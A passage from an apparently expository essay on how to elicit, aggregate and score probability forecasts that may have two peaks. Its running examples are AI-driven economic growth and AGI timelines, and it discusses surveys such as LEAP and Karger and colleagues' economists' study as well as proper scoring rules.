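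Counters are coarse, however. One counter in the 7-to-11 bin would give that range 5%, about 14 times the probability she has in mind. People also tend to spread probability too evenly across the bins they see. O'Hagan asked a small group how many medals China would win at the next summer Olympics. Those who saw a single bin for "less than 60" gave it 7.7% on average, while those who saw that range split into two bins gave the two a total of 10.4%. Splitting the gap into several narrow bins would likewise tempt people to put too much probability there.

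For this reason, and because people arrange their counters to make a nice shape, O'Hagan prefers quartiles or tertiles to roulette. That is reasonable advice for a quantity that probably has one peak. When two peaks are plausible, roulette seems the better choice, because it can show them imperfectly, while quartiles and tertiles usually can't show them at all.

Hu and Simmons (2024), in *Different methods elicit different belief distributions*, compared counters with the common alternative, a slider for each bin, in ten studies with 14,553 people. Counters generally gave more accurate distributions. Slider users tended to start with the lowest bins and put too much in them. But the results were mixed when the true distribution had a long right tail, which is the shape of the growth forecast and many others about AI.

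### Curves that the forecaster draws or adds together

Metaculus, a forecasting website, starts the forecaster off with one bell curve that she moves and stretches with a slider. She can add up to three more and give each curve a weight. The growth forecaster would put a narrow curve at 2 and a wider one at 20, weighted 70 and 30. That takes five settings (two centres, two widths and the balance between the weights) and reproduces her forecast almost exactly. Metaculus' *New feature* explains that the site added this option because one curve was often not enough, since the most likely values sometimes lie on opposite sides of the range.

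The drawback of the Metaculus format is that every forecast starts with one peak, and a forecaster in a hurry may not add a second. Two peaks are therefore good evidence that the forecaster intended them, but a single peak is much weaker evidence that she saw no gap between the likely outcomes.

Crosetto and De Haan (2023), in *Comparing input interfaces to elicit belief distributions*, tested how well people can enter a shape that they already have in front of them. They paid 372 online workers to copy target charts in 15 or 45 seconds, using one of four tools. Their accuracy score is 100 for a perfect copy and 0 for an empty chart. For targets with two peaks, the averages were:

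| Tool | Accuracy on two-peaked targets |
|---|---|
| Drawing a curve by clicking and dragging points | 54 |
| One slider per bin | 50 |
| Typing a number for each bin | 43 |
| One bell curve with three handles | 37 |

The bell-curve format imitated Metaculus's slider but did not let people add a second curve, so its low score is not evidence against the full version. The results do show how strongly a starting shape can influence people's answers. On 11 of the 24 charts, the average bell-curve user barely improved on the starting shape, while people who drew their own curve gave up on only about one chart.

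Across all shapes, increasing the number of bins from 7 to 30 cut accuracy from 70 to 26 with sliders, but only from 69 to 52 with drawing. The participants were hurried workers paid a few cents to copy pictures, and an expert with ten minutes would do better with any of the tools. But an expert also has to work out what she believes, which is harder than copying.

### The curve fitted afterwards

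An answer with two peaks can still lose one when an analyst fits a smooth curve to it. All four methods in Dstl's guide, roulette included, end by choosing the best fit from a few standard families, such as the normal, the lognormal and the gamma. None of these families can have two peaks inside its range. If an analyst fitted a normal curve to the growth forecaster's 20 counters, the curve would assign probability to the bin the forecaster left empty.

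LEAP's analysts have only each expert's quartiles. Murphy and colleagues explain that the analysts fit a beta curve when the quantity has limits at both ends, such as a percentage, and a gamma curve when it has a limit at one end, such as an amount of money. For each expert, they choose the curve that minimizes the sum of the squared differences between its quartiles and the expert's. They then mix everyone's curves into one distribution for the panel.

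The formulas show which shapes are possible. On a scale from 0 to 1, the height of a beta curve is proportional to

x^(a − 1) × (1 − x)^(b − 1)

A beta curve with parameters a and b is level where (a − 1)/x = (b − 1)/(1 − x), and at most one value of x satisfies that equation unless the whole curve is flat. A curve with two inner peaks would have to be level at three points, the two peaks and the bottom of the dip between them. The beta's single level point is a peak when a and b are both above 1, and the bottom of a U-shaped curve when both are below 1. A beta can therefore show a split between "almost none" and "almost all" but not one between 20% and 70%.

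The height of a gamma curve is proportional to x^(k − 1) × e^(−x/θ). If k is above 1, the curve has a single peak at (k − 1)θ. Otherwise it slopes down from zero. It can't be U-shaped in either case.

Suppose LEAP's analysts assumed that growth couldn't be negative and fitted a gamma curve to the growth forecaster's quartiles of 1.6%, 2.6% and 16.1%. A gamma curve has only two adjustable numbers, so it generally can't match three quartiles. The closest fit has quartiles of 0.2%, 2.9% and 16.1%. This curve peaks at zero growth and gives a 13% probability to the gap between 5% and 12%. It also gives a 13% probability to growth above 35%, which the forecaster considers almost impossible.

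That last figure shows why the tails are guesswork. Half of a forecast's probability lies outside its quartiles, and how far out it extends depends on the family of curves used to fit them, not on the expert's answer. Murphy and colleagues warn that their results may be less reliable in the tails. Variance is especially sensitive to the tails. The fitted gamma's variance is about twelve times that of the real forecast, so LEAP's finding that about half of the variance lies within forecasters depends partly on the curves its analysts chose. Few experts are likely to have forecasts this awkward, but quartiles alone won't always identify those who do.

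Some formats restrict the shape of the answers people can give. *Direct Elicitation of Parametric Belief Distributions* presents a method in which people set the mean and variance of a beta curve with two sliders. Because people can answer only with a beta curve, analysts have no fuller answer to go back to.

A simple safeguard is to show the forecaster her fitted curve and ask about its middle. Dstl recommends showing the curve and asking about its 5% and 95% points. Asking the growth forecaster whether she thinks there is a 13% chance of growth between 5% and 12% would expose the problem.

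### How much the question moves the answer

Fitting errors can matter less for a large panel than for one person. Tom Adamczewski showed this for AI Impacts in 2024, when he reanalysed Grace and colleagues' 2023 survey of AI researchers. The researchers answered before three years of rapid progress, so their forecasts are out of date, but their answers are still useful for testing methods because the survey asked nearly the same question in several ways.

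Some of the gamma curves that Grace and colleagues fitted matched the answers poorly. One respondent gave a 90% chance that the event would happen within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. This was partly because the fitting method treated a gap of five percentage points near 99% as no worse than the same gap near 50%. Adamczewski replaced the gamma with a flexible curve that passes through all three of a respondent's points. Individual curves changed, sometimes a lot, but the combined forecast barely changed.

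The method of combining the curves had a larger effect. Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities for each year, while Adamczewski took the median. In every case he plotted, the median began with lower probabilities than the mean and ended with higher ones, so it squeezed the forecast into fewer years. He also merged the question about when machines could do all tasks with the one about all occupations. His figures for when the combined forecast reaches each probability are:

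| Analysis | 20% | 50% | 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks: gamma curves, mean | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| All occupations: gamma curves, mean | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both merged: flexible curves, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

Adamczewski has very little confidence that the median is better than the mean here. The bottom row appears to show more certainty about the later dates partly because a median doesn't reflect how far the most sceptical respondents are from everyone else.

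The wording of the question mattered even more. The survey asked some people for the number of years until the event reached a given probability, and others for its probability within a given number of years. The median raw answers, before anyone fitted a curve, were:

| Event | Asked for years | Asked for probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Machines can do all tasks | 10% in 5 years, 50% in 20, 90% in 50 | 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20, 50% within 40 |
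| Machines can do all occupations | 10% in 40 years, 50% in 70, 90% in 100 | 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20, 10% within 50 |

For "all tasks", asking for a probability instead of a date raised the forecast time until an even chance from 20 years to 40. Changing "tasks" to "occupations" raised it more, from 20 years to 70. The wording may not explain all of the second difference, because people reached the occupations question after several about particular jobs, and only the tasks question told them to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

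These effects can look like disagreement. When Adamczewski charted respondents' probabilities that machines could do all occupations by 2080 or by 2100, he found one big cluster near zero and another near one. The answers about "all tasks" never split so sharply. The clusters may reflect two camps, but the chart mixes people who gave dates with people who gave probabilities. It also takes their probabilities for 2080 and 2100 from fitted curves, because nobody answered a question about those years. Charting the two kinds of question separately would show how much of the split remains.

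### Events that may never happen

Asking for dates raises a further problem, because the event may never happen. Someone who thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will never automate all occupations has no date by which she is 90% sure that it will. If the form requires a date, she has to make one up. In the 2023 survey, the median answer for a 50% chance of automating all occupations was 70 years, but the mean was about 784,000 years. A few people had evidently typed enormous numbers, perhaps to mean "never".

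The remedy is to ask first for the probability that the event will happen before some distant deadline, and then for its date if it does. LEAP did this for artificial general intelligence (AGI) in April and May 2026, defining the event as more than half of its panellists agreeing that AGI exists. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the median expert gave an 80% chance of this happening before 2100. If it did, the median quartiles for the date were 2039, 2050 and 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median date of 2047.

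To get the overall chance by a given year, one multiplies the two parts. If a single expert had given those median answers, her forecast would be:

| By the year | Chance if it happens before 2100 | Overall chance |
|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2100 | 100% | 80% |

She gives AGI only a 40% chance of arriving by 2050, and her overall chance reaches 50% in the late 2050s. The year 2050 is her median only among futures in which AGI arrives this century, so a headline that omits that condition makes her forecast seem seven or eight years earlier than it is.

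The remaining 20% covers both "never" and "after 2100", so it belongs in a separate bar beside the curve. Drawing it as a hump at 2100 would create a second peak that nobody forecast. Metaculus handles the same problem by letting forecasters put probability outside a question's range. This saves a step but makes it easier to overlook the chance that the event won't happen by the end of the range.

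The two-part format also separates two kinds of disagreement. One person may doubt that AGI is possible, while another is sure it is but expects it to take a long time. Both would give low probabilities for 2040, but only the first would give a low answer to the opening question. Splitting a forecast into cases can also help with quantities. SHELF includes a tool for forecasts with several peaks, in which forecasters first judge which case will come about and then estimate the outcome in each.

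### Picking a format

- Before running a survey, invent a forecast with two peaks and put it through the whole process, including the curve fitting. If the gap disappears, change the format.
- If there is room for only one number, ask for the chance of crossing a threshold in the suspected gap.
- For a large panel with little time, ask for probabilities at four or five fixed values. Quartiles are fine for the centre and rough spread of a forecast, but they can't rule out a second peak.
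- For a small group with someone on hand to explain, use about ten bins and 20 counters, and ask for a range first.
- For people who forecast often, offer curves that they can draw or add together, and have them practise on an example with two peaks.
- For a date, first ask whether the event will happen at all.
- If the wording might matter, give each version to a random half of the panel and keep the results apart.
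- Keep the raw answers, so that others can fit a different curve or none.

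## Asking by scenario

A forecaster with two scenarios in mind may find it hard to sum up both in one set of numbers. It is easier to describe each scenario separately and say how likely it is. Each description is a conditional forecast, a forecast of what will happen if that scenario occurs.

### How to do it

The scenarios must exclude each other and cover every possibility, so that their probabilities add up to 100%. Asking whether a single event will happen by a given date guarantees both. For the growth question, one scenario could be that AI systems can do almost all paid work by the start of the decade, and the other that they can't. Detailed scenarios tend to leave gaps between them. Designers can close the gaps by asking which scenario will be closest to what happens, or by adding "none of these" as an option with its own forecast.

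Scenarios should describe possible causes of the outcome. If a scenario were defined as "growth exceeds 10%", a forecast of growth within it would mostly repeat the definition.

Suppose the growth forecaster believes this one event would decide which world comes about, and gives it a 30% chance. If it doesn't happen, her quartiles for growth are 1.3, 2 and 2.7. If it does, they are 17.3, 20 and 22.7. Quartiles hid the gap in her overall forecast, but they work well here because her forecast for each world has only one peak.

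Economists can also use a model to calculate the outcome in each scenario, but someone still has to judge how likely each scenario is. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) calculate outcomes for modest, substantial and extreme change up to 2030 in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*. In the modest scenario, AI adds less than half a percentage point to growth by 2030.

The next step is to rebuild the overall forecast as a mixture. If scenario s has probability pₛ and cumulative curve Fₛ, the overall chance that growth will be at most x is

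F(x) = Σ pₛFₛ(x)

For growth of at most 10%, this gives 0.7 × 1.00 + 0.3 × 0.006 = 0.702. Repeating the calculation for other values of x gives the whole curve, including both peaks.

The last step is to compare the rebuilt forecast with one that she gave directly, preferably before she saw the scenarios. Suppose her direct quartiles were 1.5, 2.5 and 5, while the rebuilt ones are 1.6, 2.6 and 16.1. The upper quartiles are far apart, but the forecasts differ only slightly, since the direct one gives a 25% chance of growth above 5% and the rebuilt one gives 30%. It is better to compare probabilities, because a small change in probability can move a quantile a long way across a gap between peaks.

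The interviewer can catch some mistakes without drawing any curves. The overall median must lie between the lowest and highest scenario medians, and the same holds for every other quantile. This forecaster's scenario medians are 2 and 20, so her overall median cannot be 1.5. When her direct forecast conflicts with the one built from her scenarios, the interviewer should show her both and let her decide which to change. She may have forgotten the transformed world when she gave the direct forecast, or exaggerated its probability after seeing a vivid description of it.

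### What economists expect

*Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey that used scenarios and ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI experts (27 from industry and 25 from policy organisations), 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the American public. The survey took 8 hours on average, and the researchers paid experts $100 an hour. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, so the researchers weighted their answers by experience and region.

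The three scenarios describe what AI can do by the end of 2030:

- **Slow:** AI is a capable assistant. It writes literature reviews as well as a good PhD student and can handle half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day.
- **Moderate:** AI is an effective collaborator. It can do almost all freelance software jobs that take five days, and robotaxis can drive anywhere that people can.
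- **Rapid:** AI surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. It can compress years of research into months or days, and robots can help in any home or factory.

On average, economists gave these scenarios probabilities of 38.6%, 47.4% and 14.0%, but they disagreed a lot. A quarter gave the slow scenario less than about 17%, and another quarter gave it more than 60%.

Their growth forecasts varied much less. For average annual US growth from 2025 to 2029, the median economist forecast 2.0% under slow progress, 2.6% under moderate progress and 3.3% under rapid progress. Weighting those medians by the scenarios' average probabilities gives 2.47%, close to the median direct forecast of 2.5%. A weighted average of medians need not match the overall median, so this is only a rough check, but it suggests that the group's answers are consistent.

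For 2045 to 2049, which the researchers call the 2050 forecast, the median growth forecast was 2.5% overall and 3.5% under rapid progress. AI experts' median under rapid progress was higher, at 5.3%. Karger and colleagues note that no group forecast growth close to the 30% that some writers have discussed.

In their written reasons, economists often compared AI to electricity, cars and personal computers, which took decades to affect productivity. They also mentioned ageing populations, trade wars and shortages of energy and chips. They thought AI could become far more capable by 2030 without the economy changing nearly as fast.

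### Why these aren't two growth worlds

The law of total variance can also split a panel's variance into a part within scenarios and a part between them. In the running example, 93% of the variance is between the ordinary and transformed worlds. For economists' growth forecasts, Karger and colleagues find that only 5.1% of the variance is between scenarios for 2030, and 5.3% for 2050.

Those percentages imply that mean growth rates for 2030 differ by only about one percentage point between rapid progress and the other scenarios. For this calculation, the researchers combined slow and moderate progress into one scenario. The between-scenario variance is then p(1 − p)d², where p is the probability of rapid progress and d is the difference between the two mean growth rates. The total variance for 2030 is about 2.23, so the between-scenario part is about 0.11, and p is about 14%.

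The standard deviation of growth is about 2.0 points under rapid progress and 1.4 points otherwise. Two bell curves that wide, with centres one point apart, merge into a single peak. The growth forecaster's two worlds, by contrast, are 18 points apart.

The low probability economists give to rapid progress does not fully explain why their between-scenario share is low. If the growth forecaster cut the probability of her transformed world from 30% to 14%, differences between the worlds would still account for 93% of her variance. Separating slow from moderate progress would probably add only a few percentage points to the economists' share, because their medians for those two scenarios are close.

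### Disagreement about AI or about economics?

Tom Cunningham reviewed forecasts of AI and growth in 2025 and concluded that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". On this view, people mostly agree on what very capable AI would do to the economy and disagree about whether it is coming. Karger and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, using a finer breakdown of the variance in economists' growth forecasts:

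| Source of variance | 2030 | 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth within a scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement about growth within a scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement about which scenario will happen | 0.3% | 0.3% |

For 2030, disagreement makes up about 16% of the variance, and nearly all of it concerns growth within a scenario. Nearly all of the between-scenario share comes from individual economists' uncertainty about which scenario will happen. Marginal Revolution's blog post *Economists on AI and economic growth and employment* (2026) quotes a summary that puts this share at 5.2% and wrongly attributes it to disagreement about AI capabilities.

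Economists disagree a good deal about AI. The 0.3% is small because they think rapid progress would make only a one-point difference to growth, and the figure comes from multiplying the variance of their probabilities for rapid progress by the square of that difference. If they thought rapid progress would raise growth by 18 points, the same disagreement about AI would add roughly as much variance as their whole forecast has now.

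This suggests a way to reconcile the two positions. Among people who expect very capable AI to transform the economy, the main disagreement would be about AI's progress, as Cunningham found. Most of the economists in the survey don't expect it to, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that their sample may not include the people in industry with the most extreme expectations.

They also acknowledge that their scenarios bundle research, coding, creativity and robotics. Two economists who both imagine rapid progress may picture different AI, one barely meeting the description and the other far exceeding it. The calculation would then count the resulting difference in their growth forecasts as a disagreement about economics. The researchers think the effect is small because respondents' written reasons show that most people who departed from the descriptions did so in the same way, by assuming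 faster progress in cognitive tasks and slower progress in robotics.

### What could hide a second peak

A low between-scenario share shows that these particular scenarios don't separate the outcomes. Suppose the growth forecaster thought that the transformed world depended entirely on whether governments let companies use AI freely, not on how capable AI became. She would give the same forecast, with peaks at 2 and 20, under slow, moderate and rapid progress, so the between-scenario share would be zero. It is therefore important to examine the forecasts within each scenario, but several steps in the analysis make that difficult.

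**Fitting normal curves.** Karger and colleagues asked for the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of growth, both overall and under rapid progress, and fitted a normal curve to each set. The growth forecaster's overall quantiles are 0.9%, 2.6% and 21.7%. The least-squares normal curve peaks at 8.4%, in the middle of the gap in her forecast, and has a standard deviation of 8.1 points. If an economist's forecast had two peaks within the rapid scenario, a normal curve would merge them in the same way.

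**Dropping forecasts that don't fit together.** The researchers asked for only a median under slow and moderate progress, so they worked out the mean and variance of the combined slow and moderate scenario by subtraction. If m and v are the mean and variance of the overall curve, and m₁ and v₁ are those under rapid progress, the remaining scenario has

m₀ = (m − p × m₁) / (1 − p)

v₀ = (v − p × v₁ − p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀)²) / (1 − p)

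The second formula can give a negative answer, which is impossible for a variance. This happens when someone's overall forecast is too narrow for the probability they give to a very different rapid scenario. The researchers removed these forecasts from the analysis. They report removing 11% to 21% of economists' sets of forecasts, depending on the question and year, but their appendix lists lower figures, including 7% for growth in 2030 and 16% for growth in 2050. The appendix lists about 40% for the general public's growth forecasts.

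The growth forecaster's answers would only just pass this step. If the analysts treat her transformed world as the rapid scenario and use the normal curve above, the formulas give her ordinary world a mean of 3.4 and a variance of 4.8, instead of 2 and 1. If she rounded her 90% quantile down from 21.7 to 21, the variance would be about −5 and the analysts would have to discard her forecast. Karger and colleagues note that an impossible variance may come from inconsistent beliefs or from fitting the wrong kind of curve. The second problem is especially likely with people who expect two very different worlds, so this step could remove the forecasts that analysts need when they look for two peaks.

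**Capping extreme growth.** The researchers capped growth at 10% so that a few outliers wouldn't dominate the variance. Because faster growth is recorded as 10%, readers can see how much probability lies above the cap, but not whether it clusters at 12% or at 30%. The cap also reduces the measured spread. For example, if the centre is 2.5%, a small chance of 20% growth adds less than a fifth as much variance when it is recorded as 10%. The researchers report that some experts forecast growth well above the cap.

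The raw answers, which don't depend on any of these steps, also show little sign of a separate peak at explosive growth. For 2030, three quarters of economists put their 90% quantile for growth at 7% or lower even under rapid progress. For 2050, the median 90% quantile under rapid progress was 7%. An economist who gave such an answer could still believe in a second peak at higher growth, but would give it less than a 10% chance if progress is rapid. With a 14% chance of rapid progress, that peak would have less than 1.4% of the total probability, unless it could also arise under slower progress.

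Karger and colleagues also caution that the survey displayed past growth rates prominently, which may have kept people's forecasts close to history. They compared their results with those of LEAP, the monthly panel, which asked an abridged version of the questions in February 2026. LEAP's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice as high as in the main study, but forecast 2030 growth of 3.0% in that scenario, compared with 3.3% in the main study. Although the LEAP economists thought rapid progress more likely, they did not expect it to move growth into a separate, much higher range.

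### A share of votes reported as a probability

The probabilities of scenarios need careful wording too. In its first survey in 2025, LEAP asked what percentage of its panellists would choose slow, moderate or rapid progress as the best match for the state of AI at the end of 2030. The average expert's answer for rapid progress was 23%. LEAP's report first presented this forecast of panellists' choices as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

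These are different quantities. Imagine two experts:

- Ana thinks there is a 23% chance that AI will make such obvious progress that every panellist will choose "rapid". Otherwise, nobody will.
- Ben is certain that the evidence in 2030 will be mixed and that exactly 23% of panellists will choose "rapid".

Ana's forecast of the vote has two peaks, at 0% and 100%, while Ben's has one, at 23%. But both should answer 23%. LEAP scores this question by squared error, and for an answer a and an eventual share S,

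expected squared error = variance of S + (mean of S − a)²

The answer affects only the second term, so the best answer is the mean. For Ana that is 0.23 × 100% + 0.77 × 0% = 23%, a result she considers impossible. If the score used absolute error instead, the best answer would be her median, which is 0%. Neither answer would show that her forecast has two peaks.

LEAP asked what share of the panel would choose "rapid" progress. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, the blogger titotal distinguishes this from two questions that the report had confused with it: how likely rapid progress is, and how likely "rapid" is to be the panel's most common choice.

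Even the first two questions can have different answers, because the panel may misjudge progress. Suppose an expert gives rapid progress a 23% chance. She thinks the panel would choose "rapid" with 90% probability if progress were rapid and 20% probability if it weren't. Her probability that the panel will choose "rapid" is then 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 ≈ 36%.

It is unclear how respondents interpreted the question. The full text was three and a half pages long, mostly descriptions of the scenarios, and at least one superforecaster later admitted misreading it. titotal therefore argues that correcting the report's wording can't fully fix the result.

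The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert thinks 23% of panellists will choose "rapid". It defended the design by arguing that researchers can score a forecast of the panel's vote, whereas people may still disagree in 2030 about how fast progress has been. It also argued that the error had little effect on the report's main findings, since several other pieces of evidence supported each one. titotal accepts that the criticism applies to one question out of 18 and recommends asking directly for the probability of each scenario, then adding questions about the panel that researchers can score.

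Yarrow Bouchard, who first spotted the error, also objected in a comment on titotal's post that even the slow scenario assumed considerable progress, including household robots that could load a dishwasher. Anyone who expected less had to choose "slow" anyway, and seeing that much progress described as the lowest option may have raised people's expectations.

The economists' survey avoided the main fault by asking for probabilities, although these were still probabilities that a panel of experts would judge a given scenario the best match. If someone like Ana gave a 23% chance of rapid progress and a separate growth forecast for that case, her answers would preserve both peaks.

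### Finding the events that matter

The economists' results suggest that AI's capabilities by 2030 are a poor way to divide up the possible growth rates. Their written reasons suggest other ways to divide them, such as by how quickly companies adopt AI. A more systematic way to find good divisions is to build a conditional tree, in which each branch is an event that would substantially change the forecast.

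In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) tested the method on the question of whether AI will cause human extinction by 2100. They interviewed 21 specialists in AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each person gave a probability of extinction and then named events that would change it significantly. Each event had to have at least a 10% chance of happening, either outright or given an earlier event in the tree.

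The researchers turned these ideas into 75 questions with precise criteria. Eight superforecasters estimated how likely each event was, and the probability of extinction if it happened and if it didn't. The researchers used these answers to calculate each question's value of information, which measures how much a forecaster expects the answer to change their extinction estimate. This value is low for a question about a dramatic event that the forecaster thinks almost certainly won't happen.

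Applying a simple version of this measure to the growth forecaster shows why. Suppose she gives a 40% chance that AI will be running month-long research projects unaided by 2030. If it is, she will raise her probability of the transformed world from 30% to 60%, and if not, she will lower it to 10%. The expected squared change in her probability is 0.4 × 0.3² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.06. Learning for certain which world was coming would give 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21, so this event provides 29% of the maximum. An event that has a 1% chance of happening, but would make her 99% sure of the transformed world if it did, provides only about 2% of the maximum, because she will probably learn that it didn't happen.

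McCaslin and colleagues compared 13 of their questions with 10 popular AI questions from forecasting websites. Nine of the 13 scored higher than all 10 popular ones. Among questions due to resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. Their best question was whether AI would cause large-scale deaths and the response would be ineffective, but it provided only about 6% of the maximum value.

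The two groups also found different events informative. Superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the experts also valued questions about whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI. The evidence is preliminary, because only eight people rated most questions and they made quick judgments about remote possibilities. All the experts were highly concerned about AI risk and all the superforecasters were relatively sceptical, so the difference could reflect either expertise or prior opinion. If the difference is real, a survey of a divided panel should include branching events from both sides.

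The full process is also laborious. McCaslin and colleagues recommend shortening the interviews and turning only one or two ideas from each into forecasting questions. A survey has to limit its branches anyway, because each yes-or-no event doubles the number of scenarios. A forecaster can manage the four scenarios produced by two events in one sitting, but five events produce 32.

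## Scoring forecasts once the outcome is known

At the end of the decade, a scoring rule can be used to turn the comparison between the growth forecaster's forecast and what happened into a score. If money or reputation depends on the score, the rule also influences what she says beforehand. A poor rule can lead her to report more probability between her peaks than she believes is there, or to pretend that she expects only one of the peaks.

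### Rules that reward honesty

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier looked for a rule that a dishonest forecaster could not exploit. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is

(p − y)²

where p is the stated probability and y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, call a rule proper if no report has a better expected score than the forecaster's true belief. It is strictly proper if every other report has a worse one.

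The proof for the Brier score takes two lines. If someone believes the probability is q and reports p,

expected score = q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

= (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first part depends on the report, and it is smallest when p equals q. Suppose the growth forecaster believes the transformed world has a 30% chance. If she reports 30%, she expects a score of 0.21. If she reports 50%, she expects 0.25, and if she reports 0%, she expects 0.30.

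The squaring is essential. If the score were the plain distance between p and y, its expected value would be q + p(1 − 2q), which falls as p falls whenever q is below one half. A forecaster with such a belief would do best to report 0%, and one who believed 70% would do best to report 100%. A panel whose beliefs ran smoothly from 10% to 90% would appear split into two camps, because its members would report only 0% or 100%.

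### The cost of filling an empty middle

When there are more than two possible outcomes, three proper rules are in common use:

- The Brier score is Σ (pₖ − oₖ)², where pₖ is the probability of category k, and oₖ is 1 for the category that happens and 0 for the rest. With two categories, this is twice the yes-or-no version.
- The log score is −ln p, where p is the probability of the category that happens.
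- The ranked probability score (RPS) is for categories with a natural order. It is Σ (Fₖ − Oₖ)², where Fₖ is the probability of category k or anything lower, and Oₖ is 1 if the outcome is in that range and 0 if not. The sum leaves out the top category.

Suppose a survey asks whether growth will be low, middling or high, and a forecaster believes that the chances are 50%, 0% and 50%. These are the average scores she would expect from different reports:

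| Report (low, middle, high) | RPS | Brier score | Log score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50%, 0%, 50% (honest) | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| One third each | 0.56 | 0.67 | 1.10 |
| 25%, 50%, 25% | 0.63 | 0.88 | 1.39 |
| 75%, 0%, 25% | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.84 |
| 0%, 100%, 0% | 1.00 | 2.00 | infinite |
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | infinite |

The honest report does best in every column, but the rules differ greatly in how much they penalise a filled middle. Because the columns have different scales, we compare two mistakes under the same rule. The RPS penalises putting half the probability on a middle that she considers impossible exactly as much as leaning 75 to 25 towards one end. The Brier score penalises the filled middle three times as much as the lean, and the log score almost five times as much.

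The RPS is so lenient because it adds up the Brier scores for two yes-or-no questions, whether growth will be low and whether it will be low or middling. The honest answer to each is 50%. The report with half its probability in the middle gives 25% and 75%, so it is off by only 25 percentage points on each question.

### Credit for near misses

The RPS is sensitive to distance. If growth turns out to be low, a forecaster who was certain of "middle" would get an RPS of 1, and one who was certain of "high" would get 2. Both would get a Brier score of 2.

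*A Market for Trading Forecasts* (2022) illustrates the difference with forecasts of a wind farm's output in five bands. Two forecasters give 60% to the central band, which turns out to be right. One splits the remaining 40% between the neighbouring bands, and the other splits it between the outermost two. Their Brier scores are the same, but the RPS is 0.08 for the first and 0.16 for the second.

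Supporters of distance-sensitive rules think the first forecaster deserves the better score. Wheatcroft (2019), in *Evaluating probabilistic forecasts of football matches*, describes an influential version of this argument by Constantinou and Fenton. They argue that a home win is closer to a draw than to an away win, because fewer goals separate them, so a forecast that leans towards a draw should get some credit when the home side wins. *Sensitivity to distance and baseline distributions in forecast evaluation* points out that the usual rules ignore such an ordering of outcomes, and constructs strictly proper rules that account for it.

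The argument has some force for AI. LEAP asks how AI's impact will rank on the technological Richter scale, and reasonable judges could disagree about whether an impact is level 7 or 8. Suppose the verdict is level 7. One expert gave 40% to level 6, 10% to level 7 and 50% to level 8. Another gave 10% to level 7, 40% to level 9 and 50% to level 10. Both have a Brier score of 1.22, although the first expert was much closer. The RPS is 0.41 for the first and 1.87 for the second.

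The case for the RPS is weaker when the middle was never likely. If growth depends on whether AI research starts to speed itself up, moderate growth is not a stage between the two outcomes, and someone who was sure of it misunderstood both. When the two ends are equally likely, the RPS gives a confident forecast of the middle the same expected score as a confident forecast of one end, even though the forecast of one end has an even chance of being right. Wheatcroft quotes the statistician José Bernardo's view that only the probability near the true value should count.

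Wheatcroft also ran two simulation experiments, in which the log score identified perfect football forecasts faster than either the Brier score or the RPS. That is evidence against a general need for distance sensitivity, though the middle outcome in football, a draw, is common.

Du (2020), in *Beyond Strictly Proper Scoring Rules*, disputes that these rules reliably credit near misses. Du's example uses the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which extends the RPS from categories to quantities. Two forecasts have the same two-peaked shape, but one is shifted so that one of its peaks lies between the other's two peaks. If the outcome falls there, the shifted forecast gave it a high probability and the unshifted one gave it almost none. The unshifted forecast still gets the better CRPS, because the outcome is at its median.

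Distance also depends on the units. If a forecast puts all its probability on a single value, its CRPS is the distance between that value and the outcome. Suppose growth averages 12% a year for ten years. A forecast of 20% a year then scores better than a forecast of 2%, because it misses by 8 percentage points rather than 10. But growth of 12% makes the economy 3.1 times its original size after ten years, compared with 1.2 times at 2% and 6.2 times at 20%, so the forecast of 2% is closer when measured by final size. Du shows that a change of units can reverse a CRPS ranking in this way but never changes the gap between two log scores.

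Forecasters still get their best expected score under the RPS or CRPS by reporting what they believe, since both rules are strictly proper. The choice of rule matters when comparing forecasts that are all somewhat wrong, because, as Waghmare and Ziegel note, different rules can rank them differently even with unlimited data. A planner whose losses increase with the distance between forecast and actual growth has reason to use a distance-sensitive rule. Someone who wants to know whether the gap was real should use the log or Brier score.

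### What each answer format rewards

The growth forecaster's best answer depends on how the survey asks for it and how the organisers score it. According to Murphy and colleagues, LEAP scores probabilities with the Brier score, quantiles with pinball loss and single numbers with squared error.

**Single numbers.** *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) sets out the general result that squared error rewards reporting the mean and absolute error the median, as with LEAP's question about panellists' votes. Under squared error, her best answer is her mean, 7.4%, even though she considers that outcome almost impossible. Answering 2% would raise her expected squared error from 73.5 to about 103. Under absolute error, her best answer is her median, 2.6%. A prize for landing within one point of the outcome would favour an answer close to 2%. Each of these rules encourages her to report one feature of her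 forecast truthfully, but none encourages her to mention the second peak. Waghmare and Ziegel describe squared error applied to a forecast's mean as proper but not strictly proper, because any other forecast with the same mean would score just as well.

**Quantiles.** If she gives x as her quantile at level τ and the outcome is y, her pinball loss is

τ(y − x) if y is at or above x

(1 − τ)(x − y) if y is below x

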